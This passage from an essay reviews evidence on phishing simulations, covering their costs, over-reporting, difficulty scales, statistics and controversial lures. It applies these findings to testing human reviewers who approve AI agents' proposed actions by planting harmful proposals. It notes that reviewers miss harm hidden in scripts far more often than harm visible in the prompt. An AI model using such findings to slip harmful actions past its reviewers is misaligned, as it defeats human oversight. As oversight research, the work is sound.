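Working time is easier to measure than trust or stress. Brunken, Buckmann and colleagues (2023), in *To Do This Properly, You Need More Resources*, followed a European company with more than 30,000 employees while it chose and prepared a phishing-simulation product. One of the researchers worked inside the company's security division for five months and kept a log. The researchers estimated that staff spent 1,794.5 hours on the project before launch, worth about €54,000 in pay. The project team worked 1,566 of those hours, and the rest came from 16 other groups, including lawyers, the works council and the people who run the email system.

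The company took 14 months to reach a decision. Staff had to check fake emails and lessons in many languages, correct out-of-date employee records, test two products side by side, and argue over whether imitating internal messages was acceptable. The preparation cost less than €2 for each of the 30,000 employees. This estimate excludes the price of the product and the cost of running it. It also covers a general security course bought in the same package, so not all of it belongs to the simulation.

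The company had already abandoned one campaign. A trial with about 500 users produced about 500 mistaken reports a month, which staff had to process by hand. The manager in charge expected perhaps 10,000 a month from a full launch to 22,500 people. For its second attempt, the company insisted on a product that could sort the reports automatically.

*An Analysis of Phishing Reporting Activity in a Bank* (Doing, Barbaro and colleagues, 2024) examined 50,000 emails that staff at a bank with about 60,000 employees had reported over 15 months. Harmless emails made up 34.8% of them, malicious ones 26.1%, and the bank's own phishing simulations 23.4%. Most of the rest were dubious messages with no direct threat. Excluding the simulations, about 45% of the reported emails were harmless.

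In November 2022, the bank sent simulated phishing emails to about half its staff over two weeks. Reports of harmless emails seem to have risen during and after those weeks, but reports of malicious ones did not. This fits the prediction that tests make people more suspicious without making them better at telling malicious emails from harmless ones. In Kumaraguru's early test, people who read security advice similarly began to distrust legitimate websites.

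The bank's figures are only suggestive, though. The researchers read the rise off a graph of a single wave of tests, and did not compare the staff who got the fake emails with the half who did not. The peak in mid-December came from one genuine email, which gave staff 60 minutes to change an expired password. The number of malicious emails that people report also depends on how many attackers send, so staff may have become better at spotting them even though the number reported stayed flat.

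Over-reporting matters more to the people who assess the reports than to the employees who send them. Staff at the bank reported roughly 270 harmless emails a week, or about one per employee every four years. At that rate, having to retrieve a genuine email from the deleted folder was a small nuisance, but an outside company had to assess every report. Doing and colleagues don't treat the harmless reports as simple errors, because genuine emails often have the features that staff learn to distrust. Of the harmless emails that staff reported, 80% put the reader under time pressure, compared with 72% of the malicious ones. The researchers advise accepting that cautious staff will report such emails and answering those staff quickly.

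### A small team of reviewers

An organisation that plants proposals in an approval queue would avoid some of the preparation that Brunken and colleagues describe, because it has no outside spam filters to deal with and probably needs only one or two languages. But it would spread the cost over far fewer people. For a team of 40 reviewers, even a tenth of that company's preparation cost would come to about €136 per reviewer.

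Covert tests could harm reviewers' morale more than phishing tests harm email users', because failing might be the normal result. Most people pass a phishing test, if only by ignoring it, but 86% of the testers in Anthropic's coding study approved the dangerous command. If reviewers in a live queue did nearly as badly and each got ten planted proposals a month, most would fail at the central task of their job several times a month. Nobody has measured how people react to that. The favourable surveys covered staff who got an occasional fake email about something other than their main work, so they are weak evidence that reviewers would be equally relaxed.

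Reviewers also depend on the people who run the queue in a way that email users do not depend on the security team, because they use the queue to learn which agent made a proposal and why. A planted proposal deliberately falsifies that information. A team of ten who see this every few days, and who probably know the person responsible, may begin to doubt the information given with real proposals, or to suspect that the organiser is trying to catch them out. This is a prediction of the same kind as Volkamer and colleagues', and it could be just as hard to confirm. Reviewers might equally accept the tests as a normal part of a checking job.

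The concern about hidden mistakes carries over more directly. Suppose a reviewer approves a deletion and realises a minute later that the folder held live data. A quick call might still save the data, but a reviewer who is tested often may assume this was a test and wait for the message saying so. The organisation can remove this reason to wait by revealing every planted proposal as soon as the reviewer has decided on it, and by telling reviewers that it always does. If no message appears, the reviewer then knows the proposal was real. Reviewers also need to know that they can ask a colleague about a strange proposal without being accused of spoiling a test, because a dangerous proposal calls for a second opinion.

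A large company can use an anonymous survey to find out whether staff resent the tests. A survey works poorly with ten reviewers, because the organiser could guess who wrote what, and a response rate like the manufacturing company's would produce no answers. Someone outside the reviewers' line of management could instead talk to each of them before the first test and again after a few months. The first conversation matters most because it provides a baseline, which the phishing surveys lacked.

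### Putting a price on false rejections

Over-caution is likely to waste more working time than any other effect of the tests. A reviewer judged on the catch rate loses nothing by rejecting a doubtful proposal, but the person waiting for the agent's work has to sort out the rejection. The incentive to be over-cautious is stronger than in email, where most staff can ignore a doubtful message without anyone recording a decision.

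The extra working time adds up quickly, as this rough calculation shows. Its figures are invented, and an organisation should replace them with its own. Ten reviewers each handle 200 proposals a day, or 10,000 a week between them. They wrongly reject 1% of harmless proposals before the tests and 2% afterwards, which means about 100 extra false rejections a week. Each takes 12 minutes of staff time, because the reviewer has to write a reason, the agent's owner has to read it, and someone has to look at the proposal again. The reviewers also spend an extra five seconds on every proposal, and the organiser writes 25 planted proposals a week.

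| Weekly cost | Assumption | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Writing planted proposals | 25 proposals, 15 minutes each | About 6 hours |
| Extra false rejections | 100 cases, 12 minutes each | 20 hours |
| Slower reading | 10,000 proposals, 5 seconds each | About 14 hours |

The total is about 40 hours a week, or one full-time job for a team of ten. Half of it comes from a one-percentage-point rise in false rejections. The slower reading may be worth the time, since the organisation wants careful reading. The calculation leaves out losses from delay, which could be the largest item if an agent's work is urgent.

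Whether the extra care is worth the time depends on what it prevents. Suppose one real proposal a week is seriously harmful, and the tests raise the catch rate from 50% to 60%. The team then stops one more harmful action every ten weeks and spends about 400 extra hours doing so. At €30 an hour, the rate Brunken and colleagues used for security staff, that time costs €12,000. The expense would be easy to justify if the typical harmful action destroyed customer records, but not if it deleted a test folder that someone could rebuild in an afternoon. The ten-point improvement is optimistic, given how little the phishing trials achieved. An organisation that expects no improvement would have to justify the whole sum by what it learns about its reviewers.

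A rise in false rejections is easier to detect than a change in the catch rate, because every real proposal provides evidence about them. In this example, they would go from about 100 a week to 200, which would show within a week or two. Someone has to judge which rejections were wrong, ideally without knowing whether the reviewer was already being tested. If the organisation starts by testing half the team, it can compare the two halves over the same weeks, which the bank study did not do.

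## What a failure rate does and does not measure

A failure rate depends heavily on the email as well as on the staff. At San Diego, it ranged from 1.8% for the Outlook password email to 30.8% for the one about vacation policy. The emails were assigned at random, so differences between the staff cannot explain the gap. An email's topic is also a poor guide to its difficulty. Ho and colleagues describe both vacation policy and open enrolment (the yearly window for choosing health insurance and similar benefits) as lures about benefits, yet the enrolment email had a failure rate of only 7.6%. NIST, the US standards institute, found an even wider range across ten exercises, from 3.2% to 49.3%.

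These gaps are much larger than the 1.7-point difference that training made at San Diego. Switching from the enrolment email to the one about a login account would cut the failure rate by three quarters, to 1.9%. Rozema and Davis point out that an organisation can reach a target of around 2% just by sending easy emails.

Published benchmarks have the same weakness. KnowBe4's *2026 Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report*, from a company that sells simulations and training, puts the average failure rate before training at 33.2%. Fortra's *2025 Phishing Simulation Benchmark Report*, from another vendor, gives a click rate of 5.42%. Part of the difference may be because KnowBe4's figure covers only untrained staff, but the two companies also have different customers and send different emails. Whether an organisation's 10% failure rate looks good or bad therefore depends on which benchmark it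 is compared with.

The best remedy is to send the same email to randomly chosen groups at different times. If half the staff get it in January and the other half in June, a lower failure rate in June cannot be due to the email being easier to spot.

### How the NIST Phish Scale rates difficulty

An organisation that can't arrange this can at least rate each email before sending it. *A Phish Scale* (Steves, Greene and Theofanos, 2019) proposed a method, and the *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) gives the current rules.

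The rater begins by counting cues, which are features that could reveal the email as phishing. The more cues an email has, the easier it is to spot. The guide lists 23 kinds, including spelling mistakes, a link that hides its true address, a missing logo, time pressure and a request for sensitive information. Every instance counts, so three spelling mistakes are three cues. Up to 8 cues is "few", 9 to 14 is "some", and 15 or more is "many".

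The rater then scores how well the story fits the recipients' work, which the guide calls premise alignment. Each of five elements gets 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 points:

- whether the email imitates a workplace process
- whether it is relevant to the recipients' jobs
- whether it fits other events, such as a holiday or a new director
- whether people would worry about the consequences of not clicking
- whether they have had training or warnings about this kind of email

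The rating is the sum of the first four scores minus the training score. A result of 10 or below is weak alignment, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or above is strong. Finally, the rater looks up the combination:

| | Weak alignment | Medium alignment | Strong alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cues | Moderately difficult | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| Some cues | Moderately to least difficult | Moderately difficult | Very difficult |
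| Many cues | Least difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult |

In one of NIST's own exercises, for example, an email warned 5,024 staff of a breach in the security tokens that generate login codes and asked them to check theirs through a link. Steves and colleagues counted 12 cues, which put the email in the "some" category. The cues included "you token" for "your token", an unfamiliar web domain and a request for login details. They rated the alignment medium because about 43% of the staff had no token and many of the others would have expected NIST itself to replace one. The email was therefore moderately difficult, and 8.7% of the staff clicked.

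The 2019 version had no points for alignment, but the later rules can give the same answer. For illustration, a rater might award 4 points for imitating a workplace process, 4 for relevance, 2 for other events and 6 for the fear of losing access, then subtract 2 for training. The total of 14 means medium alignment. But NIST's yearly training emphasized not sharing passwords, and a rater who subtracted 6 points for it would get a total of 10, which means weak alignment. The email would then move to an easier category. Two people should therefore score each email separately and discuss any disagreement.

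Route Fifty (2020), a news site for state and local officials, describes an email at the other extreme. It was about safety requirements and seemed to come from the Gmail account of NIST's director. The email scored 30 of 32 possible points, and about half of the managers who received it clicked.

The scale counts each threat in an email as a cue that helps people spot it. One NIST email told staff that a filter had caught their computer visiting restricted websites, and that they might face disciplinary action. Nearly 44% of recipients clicked, and the threats probably frightened people into doing so. Three of the email's 14 cues were for threatening language. With one more threat, it would have had "many" cues and been rated easier to spot. Steves and colleagues acknowledge that a cue that makes one reader suspicious can persuade another to click.

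They also chose the boundaries between few, some and many after looking at the click rates of seven emails, so the scale's good fit to those seven doesn't validate it. Rozema and Davis ran a much larger test with 19 emails, which they present as the first large-scale validation of the scale. The click rate was 7.0% for emails rated easy, 8.7% for medium and 15.0% for hard.

Their ratings do not follow the published rules, however. A fake spreadsheet and a fake Word document each had 14 cues and moderate alignment, but they rated the spreadsheet "easy" and the document "hard". An email about software vulnerabilities had 18 cues and low alignment, which should make it least difficult, but they rated it "hard" too. The study is decent evidence that experienced security staff can tell easy emails from hard ones, but weaker evidence for the scale. Rozema and Davis also doubt that the scale will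 suit emails written by AI, which lack the spelling mistakes and other flaws it counts.

Nobody has published a comparable scale for planted proposals, but an organiser can ask two people who know the system to rate each proposal's difficulty in advance, based on how much of the harm is visible in the prompt and how well the request fits the agent's task. Reporting results for easy and hard proposals separately prevents a change in the mix from looking like better performance. If a team catches 95% of easy proposals and 40% of hard ones, its overall catch rate rises from 68% to 84% when the share of easy proposals rises from half to four in five.

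### Clicks by software

Some of the clicks in a failure rate come from software, such as Microsoft's scanner at San Diego. Antivirus programs and browser extensions also open links, to inspect them or to load pages in advance. The San Diego researchers could identify the scanner's visits by their address and discard them, because the medical centre used Microsoft for all its email. Filtering by address would not remove visits by a browser extension, which come from the employee's own computer.

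Rozema and Davis acknowledge that their data may contain false clicks and that the platform misses reports staff make to the help desk. They measured neither, but argue that their large sample limits the effect. This is only partly right, because if scanners open 2% of all links, the failure rate will be about two percentage points too high no matter how many emails go out, and a true rate of 2% will look like about 4%. A comparison between trained and untrained staff is less affected, because scanners open links in both groups.

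False clicks are most misleading in the records of individuals. An employee whose laptop automatically opens every link will fail every test and appear unusually gullible. The organisation can detect scanners in the mail system by also sending the tests to a few mailboxes that nobody reads, since any click there must come from software. This won't detect scanners on individual computers, so repeated failures within seconds of delivery are also suspect.

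Approval queues have a similar problem. If a reviewer has set the software to approve a kind of action automatically, a planted proposal of that kind will go through without anyone seeing it. That is a serious weakness in the oversight of the agent, but the organiser can't use it to judge how carefully the reviewer reads. The log has to distinguish approvals by a person from automatic ones.

### Passwords entered and emails reported

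The number of people who enter a password is a better measure of successful password theft than the number who click. Scanners that open links do not type passwords, and many people who click realise their mistake on the next page. In NIST's security token exercise, 439 people clicked, but only 107, or 2.1% of all recipients, entered anything on the page that asked for their login details. Some attacks install malicious software as soon as the page opens, so an organisation worried about those attacks should count clicks.

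Neither figure distinguishes people who recognised the email from people who never read it. In the university data that Hydari and colleagues analysed, recipients clicked 12.5% of the time, but only 35% opened the email in the campaigns that tracked opening. If 35% also opened it in the other campaigns, more than a third of those who opened an email clicked. The true share is probably lower, because many email programs block the hidden image used for tracking, so some opens go uncounted. Even so, unread email clearly accounts for much of the low failure rate.

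A report is better evidence that someone recognised the email, and in a real attack it also lets the security team delete the message from other inboxes, so speed matters. Rozema and Davis compared the times of the first report and the first click for 17 emails that received both. The report came first for nine, typically by about half an hour. Scanners could have distorted this result, since a program that opens links on delivery registers a click before anyone can read the email. A high reporting rate is good news only if staff aren't also reporting many harmless emails.

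Clicks, password entries and reports do not always change at the same rate. *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations*, by the vendor Pistachio, gives a total of 2,473,158 simulated emails, which is everything the company's platform sent in a year. Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way*, reports that the analysis covers 648 organisations and that the comparison over time uses 354,962 simulations. Between the sixth and twelfth months of a programme, clicks fell by 27%, password entries by 41% and reports by 19%. But the ratio of reports to clicks rose from 1.3 at three months to 1.8 at twelve, so an organisation that tracked only the ratio would have missed the fall in reporting.

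These figures are weak evidence that the programmes worked. Pistachio sells the product, there was no control group, and the groups at each stage overlapped but were not the same. Clicks had also risen during the first six months, which the analysis attributes to harder and more frequent tests. That may well be right, but easier tests could then explain some of the fall. About half the simulations were still labelled "hard" after the sixth month, but difficulty could have varied considerably within so broad a label.

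Approval queues avoid the problem of unread email because every proposal gets a decision, but a rejection doesn't show that the reviewer noticed the harm. A reviewer can reject a planted deletion because its description is badly formatted, without realising that it would destroy the backups. This counts as a catch, though the reviewer would have approved the same deletion with better formatting. Organisers should record the reason for each rejection and report how many reviewers identified the harm.

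### What repeat failures reveal

An organisation cannot easily infer from repeated failures by the same people that they are getting worse or that the training does not work on them. Data from Hydari and colleagues on 192,840 emails illustrate the difficulty. In the raw figures, 20.0% of people clicked again after a click, and 9.3% clicked after an email they had not clicked on.

A gap of this size can arise even if nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose a fifth of the staff click on 30% of fake emails and everyone else clicks on 5%, and these rates never change. Most of the people who click on any given email will belong to the click-prone fifth. The people who clicked will, as a group, click on the next email 20% of the time, and those who did not will click on it 9% of the time, which is almost exactly what the university saw.

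The researchers' conclusion that most repeated clicking reflects such lasting differences depends on the lower of their two estimates for the effect of the click and its training page. Lasting differences would account for nearly nine tenths of the 10.8-point gap under that estimate of 1.4 points, but only about a third under the higher estimate of 7.1 points.

A simpler standard method, which compares each person only with their own average, gives the false result that a click makes the next click 8.8 percentage points less likely. Suppose a person clicks on exactly two of ten emails at random. For each email they clicked, one of the other nine was also clicked, whereas for each email they ignored, two of the other nine were clicked. A click therefore appears to make the person more careful, but only because it leaves one fewer click among the other emails. An organisation that analyses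 its own logs could easily make this mistake and report that its training works.

The choice of emails also affects repeat failures. In the higher-estimate model, a click raised the chance of another by 4.1 percentage points when the next email used none of the same persuasive tactics, such as urgency or authority, and by 11.1 points when it used all of them. A programme that keeps sending similar emails will produce more repeat failures than one that varies them.

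Some people also end up on lists of repeat offenders through bad luck. At San Diego, 9.8% of staff failed at least three tests in eight months. Given each email's failure rate, about 5% would have failed at least three even if all the staff had been equally easy to fool. Some people are more likely to click than others, but a list of everyone with at least three failures would include many who were just unlucky.

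### How certain a catch rate is

Suppose an organisation plants 120 harmful proposals among a team's real ones, and the reviewers catch 96. The catch rate is 96/120, or 80%. Another 120 proposals of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure, so the organisation should report a range. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such exercises. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples. With p as the observed catch rate, n as the number of planted proposals and z = 1.96, its two ends are:

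(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 96 out of 120, this gives about 72% to 86%. For a single reviewer who catches 10 out of 12, it gives about 55% to 95%, so the reviewer might be excellent or miss nearly half of all harmful proposals. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives this reviewer an impossible upper end of 104%.

Rankings of reviewers are even less reliable. If ten reviewers each have exactly an 80% chance of catching any planted proposal, and each gets 12, there is a 51% chance that at least one catches all 12 and a 53% chance that at least one catches seven or fewer. A manager could therefore rank one reviewer far above another when both are equally good. Measuring one reviewer's catch rate to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 60 planted proposals, or six months of tests at ten a month.

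Good reviewers will also fail sometimes. The probability that a reviewer with catch rate c misses at least one of n planted proposals is 1 − cⁿ. For a reviewer who catches 95%, the chance of missing at least one of 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so a rule that punished any miss would punish nearly two thirds of such reviewers. By the same formula, if one real, seriously harmful proposal arrived each week and reviewers caught 95% of them, the chance that at least one got through in a year would be 93%.

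Both formulas assume that a reviewer is equally likely to catch every bad proposal and that one decision does not affect another. But reviewers have good and bad days, so their misses tend to cluster. A reviewer who catches 95% of bad proposals on average would then have somewhat less than a 64% chance of missing at least one of 20, but a higher chance of missing several.

Differences between reviewers also widen the interval for the team, at least if the organisation wants the result to apply to future reviewers and not only to those it tested. A common correction divides the number of proposals by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of proposals per reviewer and r measures, from 0 to 1, how similar one reviewer's results are to each other. If ten reviewers each got 12 of the 120 proposals and r is 0.1, the sample is equivalent to about 57 independent proposals, and the interval widens to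 about 68% to 88%. The value of r is a guess until the organisation has enough data to estimate it.

### Why false rejections count too

A reviewer who rejects 30% of proposals without reading them will catch about 30% of the planted ones. The catch rate alone therefore cannot separate the ability to recognise harm from a general readiness to say no.

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics and psychology, offers a way to separate them. Its usual measure of ability is:

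d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell harmful items from harmless ones. The formula assumes that how suspicious the items look follows a bell curve in each group, and that the two curves have equal width.

In Kumaraguru's small test of security advice, the volunteers recognised more phishing websites afterwards (88% instead of 62%) but also misjudged far more legitimate ones (41% instead of 3%). Their d′ fell from about 2.2 to 1.4, so on this measure they had become worse at telling the two apart and caught more phishing mainly because they distrusted more websites of both kinds. An organisation that tracked only the catch rate would have considered the advice a success. The figures are rough because there were so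 few volunteers.

Suppose one reviewer in an approval queue catches 16 of 20 planted proposals and wrongly rejects 0.5% of harmless ones, while a colleague catches 18 and wrongly rejects 10%. The colleague has the better catch rate but a lower d′ (2.6 against 3.4), which measures how well a reviewer distinguishes planted proposals from harmless ones. If each handles 4,000 harmless proposals a month, the colleague wrongly rejects 380 more of them. Luck could easily explain the difference of two catches, but not the difference in false rejections, which is based on thousands of decisions.

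### Harms unlike the planted ones

The confidence interval accounts only for chance variation among proposals like those the organiser planted. Suppose some of the 120 planted proposals showed the destructive command in the prompt itself, while others showed only a request to run a script, which the reviewer had to open to find the harm.

| Kind of harm | Planted | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
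|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in the prompt | 80 | 76 | 95% | 88% to 98% |
| Hidden in a script | 40 | 20 | 50% | 35% to 65% |
| All | 120 | 96 | 80% | 72% to 86% |

If 80% of the real harmful proposals were of the hidden kind, the team would catch only about 59% of them (0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 50%), far below the lower end of the overall interval. Planting ten times as many proposals in the same proportions would narrow the interval but not bring it closer to 59%.

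An organisation rarely knows the real mix of harmful proposals, because it does not know which ones its reviewers have already approved. It can reweight the results under several plausible mixes and report the range. The range still omits harms that the organiser did not think of, which may be the ones reviewers miss most often. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the organiser's favourite examples, or find harmful proposals easier to spot because the tests have made them more common. A catch rate of 80% therefore needs a description of what the reviewers caught, such as "80% of planted deletions and suspicious scripts, two thirds of them visible in the prompt".

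## Choosing what the fake item says

An organiser can easily make a test demanding by writing about something staff badly want. At San Diego, the email about vacation policy had the highest failure rate of the ten. But since 2020 at least six employers have angered their staff with fake offers of money, time off or gifts, and a university alarmed its staff with a fake case of Ebola. The objections to those emails are a good guide to what a planted proposal should not contain.

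### Fake bonuses, a day off and a ring

Tribune Publishing, an American newspaper company, sent the earliest of these emails on 23 September 2020. The email promised staff bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000, which it attributed to "the ongoing efforts to cut our costs". According to CBS News' *Tribune workers got an email dangling a bonus*, staff had just been through three weeks of furloughs, pay cuts and the loss of newsrooms. Anyone who clicked the link saw a page that began "Oops!", as VICE's *Tribune Publishing Out Evils Itself With Phishing Email Promising Bonuses* describes. In a letter published by NewsGuild (2020), nine staff unions called the email "utterly heartless". They demanded a full apology from the chief executive and asked that nobody who had clicked be made to take training. Tribune had already apologised for a "misleading and insensitive" topic, but the unions complained that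 journalists elsewhere reported this before staff heard it from the company.

GoDaddy, a domain and hosting company, made much the same mistake less than three months later. Its email of 14 December offered staff a $650 bonus in place of the annual holiday party and asked them to fill in their details by the 18th. The company had laid off or reassigned hundreds of people that year, and staff already knew they would get no bonus, according to The Hill's *GoDaddy uses fake holiday bonus notification to test employees on email phishing*. The Copper Courier's *GoDaddy Employees Were Told They Were Getting a Holiday Bonus* (2020) reported that two days after the email, the security chief told about 500 people that they had failed and had to retake a course. GoDaddy apologised to those who were upset, but it did not pay the bonus.

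In April 2021 the British rail operator West Midlands Trains sent staff a simulated phishing email that offered a one-off payment for their work during the pandemic and linked to a personal message from the managing director. The rail union TSSA's *Anger over shocking Covid bonus stunt at West Midlands Trains* puts the number of recipients at about 2,500, while Gahir (2021), in *Cynical and shocking*, gives more than 400. One worker at the company had died of Covid-19. The union demanded an apology and a real bonus, and the company replied that it had no scope for bonuses because the government was funding train operators directly. A year later Oregon Health & Science University sent employees a test email offering up to $7,500 in pandemic assistance. AP (2022) reported that the university apologised after complaints that the email had raised false hopes.

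Newfoundland and Labrador Health Services, the health authority of a Canadian province, sent its fake offer on 16 June 2026, about seven weeks after it launched CorCare, a new digital health records system. The email thanked staff for their work on CorCare and invited them to register for an extra paid day off. Canadian HR Reporter's *Nothing short of cruel* (2026) quotes a union president's statement that many members could not get holiday during the launch and that many had worked countless extra hours. Another union's statement, CUPE's *Union Health care workers deserve respect not scam emails*, accused the authority of knowingly exploiting its workers' desperation for time off. The authority apologised the next day. NL Health Services (2026) called the approach "not appropriate" and promised to review how it develops such exercises.

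In the newest case, the company that owns the New York Knicks emailed staff in late September 2026 to offer them a free championship ring in a choice of two designs. The team had just won its first championship since 1973. The company sent those who clicked to a compulsory security class. The offer was believable because basketball teams usually give rings to most of their employees, but many longtime Knicks staff will get none this time, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Knicks Sent Employees Fake Offer of Championship Rings In Phishing Test* (2026). The company defended the test but apologised to employees and fans for using the ring, according to WFTV's *Knicks championship ring email used as part of simulated phishing attack* (2026).

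Public rows like these are rare. KnowBe4, whose customer wrote the Tribune email, was sending more than ten million simulated emails a month at the time, according to *Tribune Publishing apologizes for fake bonus offer in phishing-simulation email* (Sjouwerman, 2020). But an email can also hurt people without reaching the newspapers.

### A false alarm and a cancelled email

On Sunday 18 August 2024, staff and student employees at the University of California, Santa Cruz received a simulated phishing email, presented as an "Emergency Notification", which said that an employee back from South Africa had Ebola. The campus health centre had to publish a notice the same day, *Phishing email with misleading health information* (UC Santa Cruz, 2024), to reassure everyone that there were no cases. On Monday the university's security chief apologised for causing panic, possibly undermining trust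 in public health messages, and spreading harmful information about South Africa.

Alicia Riley, a public health researcher at the university, was one of the people who complained. She told the local news site Lookout that she believed the email at first, then had doubts, checked with colleagues and reported it. The security team wrote back with the "good news" that she had identified a simulated phishing email. Riley had passed the test, but she was still furious. Reading the message was enough to cause alarm, so a failure rate would not capture the harm to people like her. Similarly, a fake bonus disappoints everyone who believes it, including those who were too busy to click.

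The company in the ETH Zurich trial planned nine fake emails but sent only eight, according to a footnote by Lain and colleagues. The ninth simulated a fraud in which a criminal poses as the chief executive, usually to obtain an urgent payment. The company cancelled it because it caused "unwanted confusion". The footnote doesn't describe the confusion, but it could easily have arisen if employees sensibly called the finance department or the chief executive's office about a strange payment request, and people there then made calls of their own.

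### The case for realistic lures

GoDaddy's chief executive, Aman Bhutani, defended the test at a staff meeting, a video of which reached The Copper Courier. He agreed that employees were right to be angry, but argued that the security chief had copied techniques hackers could use against the company, and that somebody had to "be the bad guy" and prepare people for them. Tribune used the same defence, adding that it had fallen victim to such attacks before. At Santa Cruz, a dean told staff that the Ebola test was based on a real incident (Hughey, 2024, *Update on phishing scams and cybersecurity*).

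The factual claim that criminals promise people money is correct. KnowBe4's *Hijacked by Hype*, for example, describes recent scams that use fake employee perks to steal work passwords. KnowBe4 sells simulations and benefits from such warnings, but nobody seriously disputes the claim. An organisation that never sends a tempting test email also won't know how its staff would respond to a bonus scam.

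Still, this defence does not justify the emails that caused the rows. Victims of a criminal's fake bonus offer blame the criminal, but when an employer sends one, the false promise comes from the same people who cut the pay, and they knew how the offer would sound. Although a test can copy a criminal's technique, the employer has to keep working with its staff afterwards.

The emails were also less realistic than the defence suggests. GoDaddy's came from a godaddy.com address and Oregon's from an ohsu.edu one, so an employee who checked the sender would have found a reason to trust the message. A criminal who has taken over an employee's account can send email from such an address, but most outsiders would find it much harder, and organisations exempt their own tests from the filters that might stop a forgery. ABC News' *Knicks ownership says it used employee championship rings email as phishing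 bait* (2026) reported the owner's statement that hackers had recently got in with a password stolen through "a similar phishing attack". However, 404 Media's *How Hackers Broke into Madison Square Garden* reported that the hackers had phoned a low-level employee. If so, an email about rings was poor preparation for the kind of attack that had succeeded.

GoDaddy doesn't seem to have learned much from its choice of lure either. Bhutani told staff that 10% of recipients had clicked, which is about the failure rate of a typical email at San Diego. The two workforces may differ, but I see no reason in that figure to think the company needed a fake bonus to learn that some staff would click.

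### The entrapment reply

Murdoch and Sasse call the bonus emails entrapment in *Still treating users as the enemy*, a 2021 post on Bentham's Gaze, University College London's security blog. They argue that the companies selling simulations write messages that almost everyone will click on, to show that customers need their services. In their account, employees get their hopes up, are disappointed, and are then lectured about carelessness. Murdoch and Sasse predict that people who feel betrayed will make less effort for security when nobody is watching, and that some will want to retaliate against the company.

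They also object to the fake offers of Covid vaccinations that some employers had sent, because these could make people distrust real public health messages. They argue that criminals' immoral behavior does not excuse an employer's. The security chief at Santa Cruz admitted to the same risk of distrust three years later.

Parts of this go too far. About 90% of the recipients at GoDaddy did not click, so that email was hardly irresistible. GoDaddy's own security chief designed it, and Sjouwerman describes Tribune's as a custom test by the customer, so the sellers do not deserve all the blame. Murdoch and Sasse offer no evidence that a cruel test has led an employee to attack the company. Surveys also find that most staff approve of simulations in general, although people can approve of the practice and still resent a particular email. (Sasse is an adviser to OutThink, a company that republished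 the essay and sells a rival approach to staff security.)

But a simulation can be unfair in the way the word "entrapment" suggests. In law, entrapment usually means that the authorities induced someone to commit an offence and then prosecuted them for it. A simulation is similar if the organiser makes the email as hard to resist as possible and then treats a click as the employee's fault. GoDaddy did both when it used a tempting offer and an internal address and then made everyone who clicked retake a course. For many people, opening a message about pay from their own employer is part of working there, and it isn't careless.

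Murdoch and Sasse also point out that some login methods make a stolen password useless, so they protect an account however convincing the phishing email was. This weakens the case for realistic tests, because an organisation that fears bonus scams can introduce one of these methods without testing anybody. It can also show staff a real bonus scam in training, clearly labelled as an example. This prepares them for the scam without raising anyone's hopes, though it doesn't measure how many would have clicked.

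A reasonable compromise is to copy the attackers' methods but change the subject of the email. A fake login page with a deadline can concern a shared document just as well as an offer of money. When the organisation reports the results, it should say which subjects it left out, because a low failure rate on emails about documents is weak evidence that people would resist emails offering money.

### Five tests for acceptable content

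The complaints in these cases suggest five questions to ask about any fake item before it goes out:

- Does it exploit a grievance?
- Does it make a promise that the employer will then break?
- Does it frighten people about their health or their family?
- Does it impersonate a real colleague?
- Will it spread beyond the people under test?

Whether an item exploits a grievance depends on its timing as well as its subject. An extra day off might have been a fairly harmless lure at a hospital where holiday is easy to get. So somebody who knows the staff's current mood has to read each item shortly before it goes out, and the security team may not know it well enough. GoDaddy's senior leaders did not see the email in advance, and Bhutani told staff that he did not want the security team to need his approval in future. But the reader does not have to be an executive, since anyone in the personnel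 department could have pointed out that staff had just lost their bonus.

The railway workers' union told Gahir that its members minded the false recognition more than the missing payment, so a fake thank-you letter that offered no money would also fail the second test. An employer could pass by keeping its promise, but this is expensive. The 500 people who fell for GoDaddy's email were 10% of the recipients, so paying every recipient a $650 bonus would have cost about $3.25 million. Choosing an email that promises nothing, such as a request to check a form, is much easier.

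The test about fear should probably cover people's jobs too. NIST's fake email about restricted websites threatened staff with disciplinary action, so an employee who believed it could have spent the afternoon worrying about their job, even though the email had nothing to do with health or family. Some worry is unavoidable in a security test, but a message about a deadly disease may frighten someone into phoning their children, while a message that their account will lock tonight is only a nuisance.

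Impersonation is harder to rule out because real criminals do it so often. The person whose name the organiser borrows may have to deal with replies, and staff may trust that person's next genuine message less. The managing director of West Midlands Trains probably found it awkward to thank staff for a while after the company's test used a fake message of thanks from the managing director. An organiser can avoid this by inventing a name or getting the person's agreement.

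To predict whether an item will spread, the organiser can ask what a sensible person who believed it would do. Someone who believes that there is Ebola on campus will warn other people, while someone who believes that a shared document needs a signature will just try to open it. Health workers in Newfoundland who were unsure whether the day off was real asked their union, which is how the union found out about the test. Staff are right to check with others, so if an item is likely to spread, the organiser has to change it or warn the people who will get the calls.

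The organiser should pick another subject if an item exploits a grievance, breaks a promise or frightens people about their health, because preparation can't make such an item acceptable. Problems with impersonation or with the item spreading can sometimes be fixed.

### Three planted proposals

The content of a fake item should cause less trouble in an approval queue than in email. A phishing email needs a lure, such as a promised bonus, because the recipient can ignore it, but a reviewer has to decide on every proposal. A planted proposal can be realistic without playing on the reviewer's hopes or fears, because it can copy an ordinary agent mistake, such as misunderstanding a task and asking to delete the wrong folder.

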